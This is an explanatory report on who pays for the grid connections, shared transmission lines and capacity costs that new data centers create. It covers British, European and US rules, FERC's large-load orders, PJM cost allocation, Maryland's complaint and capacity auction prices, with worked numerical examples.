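A readiness test removes weak projects, but it doesn't determine which of the rest should connect first. The British government wants strategically important projects to connect sooner. Data centers that fit the government's plan may get an earlier connection date, according to HSF Kramer's *UK grid connections reform* (2026).

The government also offers cheaper electricity in some AI Growth Zones, areas it has chosen for large data centers. In November 2025 it announced discounts of up to £24 per MWh in Scotland, and smaller ones in northern England, starting in April 2027. A 100 MW data center running at 80 percent of capacity would save about £17 million a year with the £24 discount.

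The argument for the discount is that Scotland often has more wind power than the lines to England can carry. The system operator then pays Scottish wind farms to switch off and gas plants further south to switch on. A data center in Scotland can use some of the surplus and reduce those payments, which customers fund through their bills. But it also draws power on still days, when there is no surplus, so a discount on every MWh could cost more than it saves. Whether it does depends on how often the lines are full.

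Much of the Dutch grid is full at peak times, and thousands of businesses are waiting for new or larger connections. In 2024 the Dutch regulator adopted rules that let network companies move certain applicants up the queue based on their social purpose. Projects that relieve congestion, such as suitably operated batteries, come first, followed by public safety and emergency services, and then basic needs such as housing, schools and drinking water. An ordinary data center fits none of these groups, and its owner can't move up the queue by offering to pay for the whole upgrade. Ireland instead requires new data centers to provide their own generation or storage.

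Germany charges new large customers a construction cost contribution (*Baukostenzuschuss*) in addition to the cost of their own link. Under guidance that the federal regulator issued in 2024, the network company multiplies the capacity a customer reserves by the average price it has charged for capacity over the past five years. At a price of €100 per kilowatt, a 100 MW data center would pay €10 million. The amount doesn't depend on the reinforcement the site needs, so it is easier to predict than a deep charge. It also discourages owners from reserving more capacity than they will use. Unlike the proposed British fee, the contribution isn't refunded when the data center opens. The network company uses it to lower other charges over 20 years.

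A uniform contribution gives owners no incentive to choose a site with spare capacity. To restore some of that incentive, the guidance lets transmission companies reduce the contribution by up to 80 percent where new demand helps the grid.

In December 2025 the European Commission published a grid package that proposed laws to speed up permits, plan more cross-border lines at European level and share their costs between countries. The package also includes guidance that encourages national authorities to favor projects that are ready, instead of connecting projects strictly in the order they applied. The guidance isn't binding, but countries can act on it immediately. The proposed laws must be approved by the European Parliament and the member governments. The package doesn't set a single connection charge for Europe, so the same data center can still face a shallow charge in one country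 and a large contribution in another.

### The federal proceeding in the United States

In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads to transmission. Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators* reports that Wright wanted the commission to take authority over these connections, standardize the studies for them and make large loads pay for all the network upgrades they need. The payment rule would have created a national system of deep charging.

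State regulators objected that connecting retail customers is their responsibility, and they were concerned that federal rules would displace the terms they set to protect households. A data center that connects directly to a transmission line involves both federal and state authority, because it uses equipment that FERC regulates but buys electricity for its own use, like any other retail customer. The case for federal rules is that a very large connection changes power flows and costs across several states, and no single state can regulate all of these effects.

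On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose better ones within 60 days, with a possible extension. The orders don't apply in areas without such an operator, including much of the Southeast.

FERC claimed exclusive authority over transmission service for large loads, including the studies and resulting upgrades. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) explains that states keep control of retail prices and of where companies build data centers. FERC declined to rule comprehensively on its authority over other aspects of connecting large loads, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary of the order to PJM, *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026).

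In its PJM order, FERC suggests treating a new customer as a large load if it draws at least 50 MW and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. FERC wants PJM to charge a nonrefundable application fee and set requirements that become stricter as a project advances. Applicants would have to disclose similar requests they have made for the same data center. Studies should take no more than 60 to 90 days. Engineers who recommend a conventional upgrade would have to show why newer technology on existing lines wouldn't work.

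FERC proposed that PJM and the transmission company sign a cost recovery agreement with each customer that requests service for a large load. The customer would accept responsibility for the cost of the upgrades, provide security and owe a minimum contribution based on the megawatts it requested. It would still owe that contribution if the data center opened late or used less power than planned. The transmission company would subtract the contribution from its revenue requirement. If an upgrade cost $15 million a year and the contribution came to $12 million, other customers would pay the remaining $3 million.

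FERC established a principle in its orders but asked for proposals on the size of the contribution instead of setting it. The orders therefore do not determine how close the result will come to deep charging.

Households could still pay even if the contribution covered the full cost. The customer that signs the agreement is often the local utility, which buys transmission service on the data center's behalf. FERC can make the utility pay for an upgrade, but the state commission decides how the utility divides that cost among the data center, households and other customers. FERC explicitly leaves it to the states to prevent cost shifting among retail customers.

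Conversely, a state's strict tariff may protect the utility's own households while customers of neighboring utilities pay for part of a new transmission line. Buckeye Power, which supplies electric cooperatives in Ohio, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in the area of Dominion, a Virginia utility, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. That is about $120 million per 100 MW. Buckeye has an interest in paying less, and it attributed most of the growth, but not all of it, to data centers.

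Consumer advocates from five states said the PJM order failed to address how network upgrade costs are divided, Howland reported in July in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026). FERC commissioner Judy Chang cautioned that agreements negotiated case by case may not protect customers well enough, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). Microsoft raised a similar concern in Wisconsin, where it criticized data center agreements for failing to protect ratepayers, Utility Dive (2026) reported in August. Separately, the developer PowerHouse Hillwood accused ComEd, the Chicago-area utility, of using its monopoly power to block a data center.

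In October FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan to cut power to large loads that had no matching new generation. The commission said the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The states' objection has therefore limited what grid operators can do, even though FERC has claimed authority over the studies and upgrades.

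The grid operators filed their answers to the June orders on November 16. PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Studying them together could avoid some upgrades, because a new power plant near a data center can reduce how much power has to come from far away. But a year is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind for studying a large load. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026), the transmission policy director of an association of corporate energy buyers argued that the plan would slow connections for both power plants and customers.

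Any new rules will mainly affect future projects. FERC told PJM to minimize disruption to existing agreements and to allow time to finish those close to completion. Owners who signed early can therefore generally keep their terms, and other customers will continue to pay the share of upgrade costs those terms left to them.

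## How the cost of shared lines is divided among customers

A connection charge rarely covers all the costs that a data center adds to the network. The rest goes into the network company's revenue requirement, along with the cost of existing lines, and the regulator then divides the total among customers.

### From one total to a price for each class

American regulators usually work from a cost-of-service study, which the utility prepares for the rate case. The study first sorts costs by function: generation, transmission, distribution and customer service. A data center that connects directly to the transmission system generally pays little or nothing towards distribution.

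The study then classifies each cost by what drives it. The cost of a transmission line depends mainly on how many megawatts it must carry, while energy lost as heat depends on how much power flows over the year. Metering and billing costs depend on the number of customers. Some equipment is harder to classify. A suburban street needs poles even if its houses use hardly any power, so some companies treat part of the poles' cost as driven by the number of customers. Households then pay more because they far outnumber factories and data centers.

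Finally, the study allocates each cost to the customer classes. It can divide a cost in proportion to each class's coincident peak or energy use. Under direct assignment, the customer that needs a piece of equipment pays for all of it.

Lawyers for large industrial customers tend to favor dividing costs by peak demand, since a factory that runs day and night has a low peak relative to the energy it uses. Household advocates often want energy use to count as well, arguing that a line is useful all year.

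### A 500 MW data center on a 4,500 MW network

Suppose an existing network costs $900 million a year, its customers draw 4,500 MW at the peak, and the regulator divides the whole cost among them in proportion to their demand at that coincident peak. Each megawatt costs $200,000 a year. A new data center then draws 500 MW at the peak, raising the total to 5,000 MW, so the other customers account for 90% of the new peak.

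If the new works add $100 million a year, the total is $1 billion and the others still pay $900 million. If the works add $200 million, the others pay $990 million. If they add only $50 million, the others pay $855 million. The general rule is:

other customers' bill = their share of the new peak × the new total cost

Other customers' bills stay the same if the new works cost as much per megawatt as the existing network, which in this example is $200,000 a year. Their bills fall if the works cost less and rise if they cost more. If the works cost $200 million, the data center pays $110 million, its full one-tenth share of the total, and the other customers' combined bill still rises by $90 million.

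Other customers also pay more if the data center draws less power than planned. If the company spends $100 million a year on works to serve 500 MW and the data center draws only 250 MW, other customers account for 94.7 percent of peak demand and pay $947 million. If the data center never opens, they pay the whole $1 billion, unless a contract requires its owner to pay.

Other methods give quite different results. In the table, the other customers draw half their peak on average, while the data center draws a steady 500 MW and so uses 18 percent of the energy.

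| How the regulator divides the cost | Others pay if the works add $50 million | If they add $100 million | If they add $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| By coincident peak | $855 million | $900 million | $990 million |
| By energy used | $777 million | $818 million | $900 million |
| Data center pays for the new works only | $900 million | $900 million | $900 million |
| Data center pays for the new works or its peak share of the total, whichever is higher | $855 million | $900 million | $900 million |
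| Data center pays for the new works and its peak share of the existing network | $810 million | $810 million | $810 million |

Since the 1990s, FERC has generally let transmission companies charge the higher of the two amounts, but not both in full. In the example, this "higher of" rule ensures that existing customers don't lose. However, companies usually add the cost of upgrades they consider part of the shared network to the common total and charge everyone the same average price, as in the table's first row.

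### Avoiding the charge for a few hours a year

Allocation by peak gives large customers a reason to use less power during the hours that determine their share of the costs. The best-known case is Texas, where companies on the main grid share transmission costs according to demand in four 15-minute intervals, the busiest in each of June, July, August and September. Many large customers pay according to their own average draw in those intervals. Households mostly pay per unit of electricity, so they save hardly anything on transmission by switching off the air conditioner for one afternoon.

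If the charge is $70,000 per MW a year, a data center that draws 500 MW in all four intervals owes $35 million. If it starts its backup generators, discharges batteries or postpones computing, and draws nothing from the grid in those intervals, it owes nothing. The intervals total one hour, but the owner learns which ones counted only afterwards, so it has to cut its grid use on every afternoon that might set the month's record. If the data center draws nothing in three of the intervals and 500 MW in the fourth, its average is 125 MW and it owes $8.75 million.

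The network still costs the same, so other customers pay the difference. In the 500 MW example with $100 million of new works, a data center that cuts its demand to 100 MW at the peak pays about $22 million instead of $100 million. Other customers pay $978 million instead of $900 million.

A reasonable argument for rewarding such cuts is that if planners can count on them, they can build fewer lines and power plants to meet demand at the grid's busiest hour. But this saves money only on future construction, while most of the charge pays for lines that already exist. The line to the data center must also be able to carry 500 MW during the rest of the year.

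Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, required the Public Utility Commission of Texas to evaluate whether the four-peak method still assigns costs appropriately and to amend its rules by December 31, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Request for comments on Texas PUCT draft report regarding transmission cost recovery*. The commission's draft, *Proposal for Publication of Amendments* (2026), published in July, would replace the four peaks with twelve, one a month, and measure each over 30 minutes.

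With twelve peaks, a data center would have to cut its draw for at least six hours a year instead of one to avoid the charge entirely. It would also have to guess the busiest half hour in mild months, when demand is similar on many days. But missing one peak would cost less, about $2.9 million in the same example, because each peak would count for a twelfth of the average instead of a quarter.

The change would also move costs between customers who don't try to avoid the peaks. Texas households use the most power in summer. Suppose they draw 3,000 MW at the four summer peaks but average 2,000 MW over the twelve monthly ones, and the only other customer is a data center that always draws 500 MW. The data center's share of the costs would rise from 14 to 20 percent. A factory that runs steadily all year would pay more for the same reason, even if it has been there for decades and caused none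 of the recent growth.

Neither method makes a data center pay for the particular upgrades it needs. Masum (2026) reported in August, in *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?*, that Texas planned to charge large data centers for the wires that connect them but hadn't settled whether they must also pay directly for upgrades to the wider grid.

### Sharing lines across thirteen states

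Before any state can divide transmission costs among customers, PJM has to divide them among its zones, which mostly match the local utilities' service areas. PJM's *Motion to Dismiss, Conditional Motion to Intervene, and Answer* (2026) sets out the method for lines of 500 kilovolts and above, and for some slightly lower-voltage ones.

PJM divides half the cost among all zones in proportion to their peak demand. Engineers call this a postage-stamp charge because the price doesn't depend on distance. To divide the other half, PJM models how electricity would flow from generators to each zone and charges the zones according to how much they use the new line. For most smaller lines, PJM allocates the whole cost by flow.

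If a zone has 15 percent of PJM's peak demand and takes 60 percent of the flow on a $1 billion line built mainly for its data centers, it pays the average of the two shares, which is 37.5 percent, or $375 million. A neighboring zone with 8 percent of the demand and 5 percent of the flow pays 6.5 percent, or $65 million. Other zones pay the remaining $560 million.

PJM recalculates the shares every year, so a zone pays more as its data centers grow, but with a lag. PJM divides the postage-stamp half according to each zone's peak demand in the twelve months to the previous October, as FERC explained in a May 2026 order (FERC, 2026). PJM therefore plans a line using forecast demand but charges for that half using past demand. If the forecast data centers never open, their zone's share never rises, and customers in other states keep paying for much of the line.

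The half-and-half split is a compromise that came out of years of litigation. PJM used to spread the whole cost of its largest new lines across the region. Utilities in the west objected that lines in the east did little for them, and a federal appeals court rejected FERC's reasoning for the old method in 2009 and again in 2014. FERC approved the current method in 2013, between those rulings. In 2022 another appeals court upheld a settlement based on the current method and said that arguing for 60:40 instead of 50:50 would be a quibble.

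### Maryland's complaint

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, a state agency that represents households in utility cases, had earlier protested paying for $5 billion of transmission projects. The projects were mainly meant to serve 7,500 MW of new data center demand that Dominion expected by 2027, mostly in Loudoun County, Virginia. FERC replied in 2024 that the agency should have filed a complaint against the rule itself, and the agency filed one in May 2026.

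The complaint covers more than $22 billion of projects from three rounds of PJM planning. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) calculates that PJM's rules assign Maryland $2.0 billion of the capital cost, which will add $1.6 billion to customers' bills in the state over the first ten years. Over that period, an average household would pay $345 and an average industrial customer $15,074. The agency expects little growth in Maryland's own demand and attributes most of the need for the projects to data centers elsewhere, especially in Virginia, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Illinois.

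The agency argues against the postage-stamp half on the grounds that a line built to fix an overload near a cluster of data centers doesn't benefit the whole region. It objects to the flow half because some upgrades keep voltage stable or protect equipment from the surge of current in a short circuit, and the customers who benefit from these upgrades aren't necessarily the ones whose power flows over the line. Appeals courts have twice faulted FERC or PJM for relying on flow in such cases. Data centers can cause this kind of problem. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of them in northern Virginia suddenly switched to backup power after a lightning strike.

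FERC is already revisiting part of the flow method in an older dispute with New York utilities. Climate Solutions Law (2026) reports that in March the commission rejected an earlier proposal and settlement and ordered a further paper hearing on whether flow is a suitable measure for short-circuit projects.

About two-thirds of Maryland's $2.0 billion comes from the flow calculation, and $679 million comes from the postage stamp. Abolishing the postage stamp alone might therefore help Maryland less than the method's critics expect, because PJM's model shows a good deal of power reaching Maryland over the new lines. The agency wants PJM to go further, by identifying the costs data centers caused and charging them to the zones where the data centers are or, depending on FERC's wider reforms, to the data centers themselves.

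PJM answered in July that Maryland relies heavily on these lines. The state imports about 40 percent of its energy. At peak times Maryland and Washington together import more than any other part of PJM except Virginia, and they could overtake Virginia as about 2,000 MW of power plants close. PJM added that plant closures, like growing demand, create a need for new lines, and that one zone partly in Maryland also has substantial data center growth.

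In the past, the utilities that own the lines defended the postage stamp method by arguing that high-voltage lines bring wide benefits that are hard to measure, such as fewer outages, lower losses and access to cheaper power plants. FERC agreed when it approved the method. PJM now argues that FERC would have to reverse that finding to side with Maryland.

PJM also warns against returning to an older method, which charged the zones whose demand was overloading the network when engineers found the problem. In 2012 FERC concluded that this method fixed each zone's share of the cost at a single moment, even though a line can last 40 years or more, and missed benefits elsewhere in the region. The method could also charge nothing to earlier customers who had used nearly all the capacity, if a newcomer then took the last few megawatts.

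PJM could plan the same network without data centers to see which projects they made necessary. Maryland is asking for such a study. PJM replies that it plans for all needs together and doesn't attribute individual lines to types of customer. The study would involve some arbitrary choices, since one line can solve several problems, but PJM already runs similar models to decide what to build. A rough estimate could still be fairer than assuming that every zone benefits in proportion to its peak demand.

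FERC doesn't appear to have ruled on the complaint yet. Maryland's people's counsel, David Lapp, told Inside Climate News that FERC's June order on large loads shares the complaint's aim but doesn't directly address the big regional lines (*FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs*).

PJM's other defense is that states can charge data centers more. That helps households in Virginia but not in Maryland. As the Maryland congressional delegation wrote in a letter to FERC supporting the complaint, Maryland's regulators can't assign costs to data centers in other states.

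### Connection costs that everyone shares

Other customers can also end up paying for smaller, local projects. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025) puts the cost of connecting data centers in seven PJM states at $4.3 billion for projects approved in 2024. The states are Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Virginia and West Virginia.

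The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, searched the local transmission plans that utilities present to PJM for projects meant to connect data centers, then traced the costs of those projects into PJM's regional plan. According to the group's *Data centers are already increasing your energy bills*, many of the connections cost between $25 million and $100 million each, and they often include transformers and other equipment on the data center's own land.

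Even under shallow charging, a customer normally pays for its own link to the network. The group found that in these cases utilities were adding the cost of these links to the total that all their customers share. Utility Dive reports that the group blames a "regulatory gap". PJM checks that a local project won't harm the rest of the grid but doesn't decide whether it is needed, and the utility can then recover the cost through its formula rate.

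The $4.3 billion is the cost of building the projects, not a yearly increase in bills. In the earlier examples, each $100 million of investment added about $10 million to the first year's revenue requirement, so these projects would add about $430 million. Data centers pay part of that through their own transmission charges, which also help pay for the older network. The group also had to rely on the limited information that utilities gave PJM, as E&E News noted in *Data center boom sparks sticker shock for PJM ratepayers*. The group's figure is good evidence that utilities spread these costs, but it doesn't measure how much worse off other customers are.

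A calculation by the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, comes closer to measuring the loss. Its *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order* (2026) describes a hypothetical 200 MW data center that needs $232 million of transmission works. The works add $36 million to the first year's revenue requirement, and other customers pay $15 million, or 42 percent, of that increase. The works cost $180,000 per MW a year, but the data center pays only $105,000, so other customers' bills rise. The agency chose the numbers, and cheaper works would reverse the result. However, the example leaves out the large regional lines, which could add to the cost.

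The Illinois attorney general and consumer offices in Ohio and Delaware joined that filing. Ohio and Illinois have some of PJM's fastest data center growth, so their households have reason to worry about local projects as well as lines for Virginia.

Utilities argue that these costs should be shared because a new substation becomes part of a connected network and can serve other customers later. FERC and the courts presume that improvements to such a network benefit everyone on it. The utilities' argument is reasonable for a substation beside a growing town, but much weaker for a transformer on a data center's own site, because the transformer may never serve anyone else.

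### Special contracts

Some data centers pay prices set by special contract instead of published prices. The utility and the customer negotiate the terms, and the state commission approves them. In a Harvard Law School paper, *Extracting Profits from the Public*, Martin and Peskoe (2025) argue that utilities can use such contracts to offer technology companies discounts and recover the difference from the public.

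Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings on data center prices. In their account, a utility has a strong incentive to attract a data center because it earns a return on the equipment it builds to serve it. If the contract price is too low, other customers can end up covering the shortfall through higher prices after the next rate case. Commissions often keep the contract terms confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the price covers the cost. Utility Dive reported that Martin and Peskoe also think the complexity and subjectivity of ratemaking help utilities hide overcharging.

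They identify two other ways data centers' network costs can shift to other customers. The gap between federal and state regulation lets transmission costs enter household bills before a state has decided whether data centers should pay more of them. A data center can also co-locate, connecting directly to a power plant, and may then avoid some network charges while still relying on the grid for backup.

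Utilities reply that a discount can leave everyone better off. In the 500 MW example with $50 million of new works, the data center would ordinarily pay $95 million a year. If the utility offers it a contract at $70 million, other customers pay $880 million, which is still less than the $900 million they would pay without the data center. At $40 million, the contract doesn't even cover the new works, and other customers pay $910 million.

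The $70 million contract benefits other customers only if the data center would have gone elsewhere without the discount. If it would have come anyway, the discount costs them $25 million a year. A commission can't easily test a company's threat to go elsewhere, and the utility has little reason to.

Martin and Peskoe don't estimate how much money utilities have shifted in total. Their evidence on incentives, rules and secrecy shows that utilities could shift costs without anyone outside the negotiations noticing. To show that a particular contract harms households, a commission would need the contract price and an honest estimate of the extra cost of serving the data center. It could publish at least the cost estimate without revealing much about the data center's business.

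The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group in the United States, says its members are committed to paying their full cost of service. Virginia's legislative auditors concluded in 2024 that data centers there were doing so under existing rates, but warned that further growth would probably raise other customers' costs. Data centers can pay their full cost of service and still raise other customers' costs, because a customer's "cost of service" is whatever share the allocation method assigns to it. The large technology companies went further in a pledge they signed at the White House in March 2026, promising to pay for the network upgrades their data centers need so that households don't have to, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *OPC complaint challenges PJM cost rules for unfairly assigning $2 billion* (2026). In the example with $200 million of works,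 a data center owes $110 million a year if it pays its cost of service and at least $200 million if it keeps the pledge.

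## How data center demand raises capacity prices

The owner of a data center could pay for every line and transformer the site needs and still raise other customers' bills, because the site also adds to the need for power plants. In PJM's region, plants earn a capacity price for being available, on top of the price of the energy they sell. This is a supply cost, not a network cost, so connection charges and transmission rates don't cover it. It is still part of the same dispute because it adds to the same household bills, and because late grid upgrades can raise it by keeping plants' electricity from reaching customers.

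### How a capacity auction works

PJM normally holds its main auction about three years before the delivery year, which runs from June to May. Its planners forecast peak demand, then add a reserve margin for breakdowns and unusual weather, large enough that they expect a shortage on only one day in ten years. For 2028/29, they forecast a peak of 165,954 MW and added a 20 percent margin, which meant about 199,000 MW of installed capacity.

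PJM credits each power plant only with the output it expects when the system is most at risk, because gas plants can fail in a cold snap and solar farms produce nothing on a winter evening. In PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), the credit averaged about 78 percent, which converted 199,000 MW of installed capacity into a target of 156,013 MW. PJM buys and prices capacity in these credited megawatts.

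Plant owners then offer their capacity at a price, and so do companies that pay customers to use less at peak hours. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026), it pays every accepted seller the same clearing price, however little the seller asked for. PJM also buys somewhat more when capacity is cheap and less when it is expensive, following a demand curve that it draws up before the auction. The yearly cost is:

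cost = price per MW-day × MW bought × 365

In July 2026 PJM bought 138,318 MW at $325 per MW-day, which comes to $16.4 billion.

PJM charges this cost to the companies that supply customers, roughly in proportion to those customers' demand at peak hours. At $325 per MW-day, a kilowatt of capacity costs about $119 a year. Capacity for a household that draws 2.5 kilowatts at the peak costs its supplier about $300 a year, compared with $26 at the 2024/25 price. Some households see less of this increase because their utilities own power plants or bought capacity earlier under long contracts.

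### Why a little more demand can cost so much

Suppose a region needs 100,000 MW, and existing plants offer 101,000 MW at $50 per MW-day. Another 2,000 MW comes from old plants that need repairs to stay open, and their owners ask for $300. PJM can meet the whole need at $50, so capacity costs $1.8 billion a year. If data centers add 2,000 MW to the forecast, PJM has to accept some of the $300 offers, and because every seller gets the same price, the yearly cost rises to $11.2 billion.

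Demand rose by 2 percent, and the total cost rose sixfold. The 2,000 MW for the data centers accounts for only $219 million of the total. Nearly all of the increase, $9.1 billion, comes from paying $250 more a day for each of the 100,000 MW that other customers already needed.

If demand rises by another 2,000 MW, the region runs out of offers, and the price rises to the maximum that the demand curve or a cap allows. The sloping demand curve makes the jumps smaller than in this example, but they can still be large. S&P Global (2026) modeled PJM's prices with a newer load forecast and found that 8 percent more demand in 2040 would add $104 per MW-day.

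The high price is meant to keep old plants open and persuade developers to build new ones. But a new gas plant takes years to permit, connect and build, and data centers can start operating sooner. Until new plants are running, customers pay the higher price without getting much extra capacity.

### PJM's results since 2024

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) lists the prices and total costs below. The first row shows figures from before the increase for comparison.

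| Delivery year | Auction held | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Temporary price cap | Reserve margin (target) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | December 2022 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | None | 20.4% (17.7%) | None |
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | None | 18.5% (17.8%) | None |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $329.17 | 18.9% (18.6%) | None |
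| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $333.44 | 14.9% (20%) | About 6,500 MW |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $325.00 | 14.7% (20%) | 6,831 MW |

These prices apply to most of the region. In 2025/26, capacity in Dominion's zone and the Baltimore area cleared at much higher prices, so the total is higher than the formula's result.

The jump from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion overstates how much more expensive capacity became, because Dominion's zone had been supplying its own capacity outside the auction and rejoined that year. PJM also changed how it credits plants, which reduced the capacity the same plants could sell. But the price itself rose more than ninefold and has stayed high.

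Since then the total has barely changed, because the price has been at the cap three times in a row. The growing shortage shows up in the reserve margin instead. A shortfall means PJM's operators will have less spare capacity in 2028/29 if a heat wave coincides with several plant failures, but it does not make blackouts certain.

Data centers account for most of the recent growth in demand. In its December 2025 results, PJM (2025) reported that its peak forecast had risen by about 5,250 MW in a year, and attributed nearly 5,100 MW of that to data centers. Meanwhile, the new capacity that cleared fell from 2,668 MW to 774 MW and then to 525 MW over the last three auctions, according to POWER Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*.

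### Where late power lines come in

PJM limits how much capacity each area can count on from outside, based on what the transmission lines can carry in an emergency. An area that reaches its limit has to buy from local plants, even if cheaper ones are available elsewhere. Suppose the limit forces an area to buy 7,000 MW from local plants at $100 more per MW-day than the rest of the region pays. The extra cost is about $256 million a year, more than twice the first-year cost of the $1 billion transmission project in the earlier examples.

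Before the July 2026 auction, delays to transmission upgrades significantly affected the import limits for Dominion's zone and much of the mid-Atlantic. This made no visible difference to the price because every area was already paying the cap, but it could have mattered more without one. When PJM reran the auction without a cap, most of the region cleared at about $555, but ComEd's zone around Chicago cleared at $777 because it couldn't import enough.

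ComEd's import limit for 2029/30 fell by 68 percent, partly because of growing demand from data centers. Neither ComEd's zone nor Dominion's can import all the power it might need in an emergency. In the area around Baltimore and Washington, a new 500-kilovolt line and other upgrades raised the limit by 37 percent. Paying for a line can therefore save customers money on capacity, though a household that sees only the transmission charge can't see those savings.

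### What the market monitor attributes to data centers

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates the effect of data centers by recalculating the results of each auction. It removes existing and forecast data centers from the demand forecast, keeps the sellers' actual offers, and compares the resulting cost with the actual cost. Its *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025) uses the same technique to test the effect of a price cap and floor.

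PJM's market monitor estimates that data centers added $6.3 billion to the cost of the July 2026 capacity auction, or 38 percent of the $16.4 billion total (Utility Dive, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, 2026). Over the last four auctions, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total to them, or 46 percent. These amounts are increases in the whole region's cost, including the part that data centers pay themselves.

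The estimates have fallen with each auction, from $9.3 billion for 2025/26 to $7.3 billion, $6.5 billion and $6.3 billion, even though the forecasts include more data centers each time. This is in large part because the cap holds down the actual price, while the price without data centers can still rise towards the cap, which narrows the gap between the two prices. Without the cap, the estimates for the last three auctions would have been higher.

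Critics of the method point out that demand was only one cause of the tight supply. Charles River Associates' *Grid Under Pressure* counts nearly 60 GW of coal, gas and other thermal plants that have closed in PJM since 2010, mostly old plants that lost money while gas was cheap and demand was flat. A fast-track program to connect new plants found less than 10 GW of gas, nuclear and storage capacity that could be ready by 2031. In the example above, if owners had kept another 2,000 MW of $50 plants open, the data centers wouldn't have changed the price.

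PJM's own rules may also have raised prices. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame the auction's design and the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They rebuilt the model and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the rebuilt model to clients, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. The $12 billion can't simply be added to or subtracted from the monitor's figure, because overstating the capacity PJM needs would tighten the auction and make each new data center raise the price by more.

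As with a shared power line, it is hard to say which customers caused the cost, because removing 2,000 MW of air conditioning from the example would lower the bill just as much. If an analyst reran the auction without each group of customers in turn, the estimates would add up to far more than the total. Singling out new demand is easier to justify, but the monitor also removes data centers that have been running for years. Without those data centers, owners would probably have closed more power plants, and capacity would have cost more than it does in the rerun.

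The estimates are good evidence of how much lower prices would be if data centers were removed from the forecast and every plant stayed in the market. They are much weaker evidence of what data centers owe other customers. But the main criticisms don't show that data centers are blameless. Plant retirements and slow grid connections explain why PJM had so little spare capacity, and data centers accounted for nearly all the demand growth that used it up.

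Some of that growth may never happen. PJM's forecast relies on what utilities report about future large loads, and R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* argues that the resulting demand sometimes "defies logic". If a data center is never built, customers can still pay a higher price for a full year because the forecast included it. PJM later holds smaller auctions to adjust how much capacity it has bought, but sellers keep the price they won in the main auction.

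### The price cap

In 2024, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Comments and Answer of Consumer Advocates* estimated that the next capacity auction could cost up to $37.4 billion, based on a planned maximum price of about $696 per MW-day for 147,264 MW over 365 days. That December, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint at FERC to lower the maximum. He and PJM settled on a cap of about $325 per MW-day and a floor of about $175 per MW-day for two delivery years. FERC (2025) accepted the plan in April 2025, over the objections of the market monitor and some plant owners.

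The $37.4 billion figure was a worst case. Utility Dive reported the monitor's estimate that the cap saved $3.2 billion in the 2026/27 auction, and it put the saving for 2027/28 at $9.9 billion. PJM reran the 2028/29 auction without the cap and got a total of $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than customers will pay.

The White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states called for extending the price collar in January 2026, and PJM's board agreed in February, in *Board Decision on Price Collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 Capacity Auctions* (2026). FERC approved the extension on April 28. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, said it would save customers $27 billion, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Moore Locks In PJM Price Cap Through 2030* (2026). The $13.3 billion for the first of the two auctions is about half of that, so his figure is plausible if the second auction saves a similar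 amount.

Those savings come out of plant owners' revenue, and critics usually object that owners will respond by building less. PJM's rerun of the July auction without a cap secured only 77 MW more, which offers little support for this objection in the short term. But a rerun uses the offers that sellers made, so it can't include a plant that a developer gave up on years earlier because prices looked too low or too uncertain. Critics also object to how often the rules change, since a developer borrowing money for 20 years cares about later auctions as well as the next one.

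The price cap still applies to the 2029/30 auction, which the American Public Power Association says closes on December 15, 2026. PJM has set the cap for that auction at $337.83 and forecast peak demand 3.6 percent higher than for the year before. The cap has not yet been extended beyond 2029/30. The ordinary maximum is about $550, so if supply is still short when the cap ends, the price could rise by more than 60 percent in one auction.

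### Buying new plants outside the normal auction

In the normal auction, a developer can be sure of the price for only one year, which makes it hard to finance a plant that takes decades to pay off. PJM concluded in May 2026 that its market design can't secure enough supply, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). In January, the White House and governors had proposed that PJM make a one-time "backstop" purchase from new plants under long contracts and charge the cost to the large loads that made it necessary.

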